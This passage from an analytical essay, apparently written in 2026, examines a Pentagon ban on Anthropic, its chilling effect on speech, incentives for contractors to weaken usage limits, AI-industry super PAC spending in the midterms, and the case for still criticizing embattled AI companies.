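The exception is the draft bill that leaked in October, which would require officials to go to court before blocking a model. Cimino defended the requirement as protection against abuse, which Anthropic had good reason to fear after February and June. It is the best evidence that government hostility led a safety-minded developer to propose weaker rules, but it isn't conclusive, because most companies would prefer a regulator with less power over them, whoever was president.

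In March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws. In June 2026, it proposed federal duties for developers while still asking for preemption of state laws. Nothing on the public record connects this change to government pressure.

### Did the ban deter others from speaking?

Judge Lin concluded that it would, though the legal test for retaliation did not require her to identify anyone who had actually kept quiet.

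Lin relied partly on briefs from 38 AI company employees and from trade associations. According to her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the employees warned that the measures could "chill open deliberation", and the associations' members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". Lin also inferred from officials' conduct that they were making a public example of one company to deter others, "presumably" other AI companies and defense contractors.

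In the D.C. Circuit case, TechNet and three other associations said the Pentagon may have violated the First Amendment by compelling Anthropic to alter its "expressive product". They said their members had an interest in protecting their own speech.

These briefs are good evidence of fear, but only weak evidence that fear has kept people silent. The 38 employees spoke publicly by filing theirs, as did the OpenAI and Google employees who supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Alex Turner criticized Google's Pentagon contract while working at Google DeepMind. OpenAI opposed the designation, and Microsoft filed a brief for Anthropic and still got a classified agreement.

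On the other hand, anyone the ban silenced probably would not have filed a brief about it. A researcher could check for such silence by comparing how often Pentagon suppliers commented publicly on military AI before and after February 2026, or by surveying their employees anonymously. Without such research, the evidence shows only that many people were worried and that some of them spoke anyway.

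### The incentive for contractors

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives contractors a more concrete reason to change their behavior. As CCIA points out, the majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a contractor can become a supply chain risk just by openly restricting its product. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that this would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable, which could describe several of the companies replacing Anthropic.

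Suppose a company sells the Pentagon $40 million of software a year for analyzing drone footage, and forbids customers to use it to identify protesters. If the company thinks the rule has a 1-in-20 chance of leading to a designation that costs it one year of those sales, the rule has an expected cost of $2 million, before legal fees. The company could delete the rule, or it could rewrite it to forbid only illegal identification, which would look better than deletion but add little to existing law. Several of the limits in OpenAI's first published contract language with the Pentagon worked in much the same way as such a rewrite.

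The most effective limits carry the most legal risk, because a filter that reliably blocks a forbidden use may also block a lawful order. The majority counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic. Yet OpenAI controls its own filters on the Pentagon's classified networks, and officials have not designated it. Whether a contractor is designated seems to depend at least as much on officials' goodwill as on the contractor's terms.

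A developer can also lose customers over restrictions those customers never objected to. The designation covers only Pentagon work, but lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Thayer would presumably welcome some of this, since he thinks a critical military supplier should not control lawful uses of its technology. A buyer may reasonably want suppliers to drop terms that get in its way, but the Pentagon can achieve that by choosing among bids, without threatening to label the losing bidder a danger to the country.

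The pressure is weaker in civilian contracts, where the GSA dropped its proposal to stop models from refusing requests because of a developer's policies. It could also ease in military contracts if the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case, as Morse expects, and adopts Henderson's reading.

### AI companies turn to elections

Developers and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. Much of their money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate that spending with candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, writes that they borrowed this model from the cryptocurrency industry, which had used a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties.

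These groups wanted lighter regulation or generally supported the industry:

- Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It had raised more than $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its biggest donors.
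- Innovation Council Action, which Sacks backs, pledged about $100 million, according to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. It planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).
- Meta put $65 million into two committees that an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists as dormant.

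These groups wanted stronger safeguards:

- Public First Action, a nonprofit with several affiliated super PACs, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Up to then, a quarter of that at most came from Anthropic.
- Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, had nearly $400,000 on hand in the middle of the year, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

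Leading the Future began in August 2025, six months before the ban, and Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action 12 days before Hegseth's ultimatum. Neither was a response to the ban. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, three weeks after Lutnick lifted the export controls, so official hostility had not stopped its political spending.

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence elections. The condition has a limited effect because a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

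The most expensive fight was a June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Estimates of total spending range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Fortune, 2026). The higher figure appears to include spending by other safety groups.

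Molly White, a writer who tracks this spending, said before the vote that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates considering stricter rules (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either.

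The industry then became more cautious. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Of those races, they spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where they put $4.8 million behind the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

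Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won control of Congress that year, and most of the Republicans that either side backed in close races lost, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than their position on AI.

### Criticizing a company that officials are attacking

People who press developers to keep their safety promises now have to consider how the government might use their criticism. An official who opposes all limits on military AI could cite Anthropic's broken pause commitment as proof that its principles were never serious. The Pentagon's formal case shows no sign of this. Michael did not include the revised safety policy among his reasons for saying Anthropic had become a risk.

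Critics with opposing aims are less likely to be mistaken for allies when they say what they want instead. In October 2026, for example, Hashim attacked Anthropic's draft bill because it would make dangerous models too hard to block, while Sacks attacked it because it might eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

There is a case for criticizing Anthropic less harshly while officials are attacking it. A company that loses business because of two safety limits may decide that it can't afford others, and outside criticism further penalizes it for having made promises. Competitors might decide to promise little so that critics have less to hold them to.

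But the government's hostility also gave Anthropic a reputation to defend. The company told customers, courts and investors that it would rather lose the Pentagon's business than give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so everyone would notice if it gave them up now. Critics can use this to press the company to keep its limits, but they would lose that leverage if they treated it as too embattled to criticize.

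Criticism also seems to have had some effect. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance limits within days of a public outcry over its Pentagon deal. After safety advocates attacked Anthropic's bill, Cimino accepted that the preemption language needed changes. Criticism may not have been the only cause in either case, but neither company would probably have moved so soon without it.

Excusing broken promises would do harm beyond one company. After the pause commitment ended, Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" GovAI notes that voluntary policies also served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but leaves much of the content up to them. California will therefore have less to enforce if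 companies can weaken their promises without complaint.

Public opinion makes it easier to criticize both the companies and the government. Shortly before the midterms, Sledge described soaring public outrage over data centers and AI's threat to jobs. In November, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centers helped shape important races, and voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

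A politician who attacks safety rules therefore takes some risk. The risk may be small, because someone who votes against a data center may be thinking about electricity prices or jobs and have no opinion on what Claude is allowed to do for the military. No official is known to have suffered politically for the ban on Anthropic. Campaigners who want voters to care about usage policies would still have to persuade them, and they would be more convincing if they asked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep the same limits.
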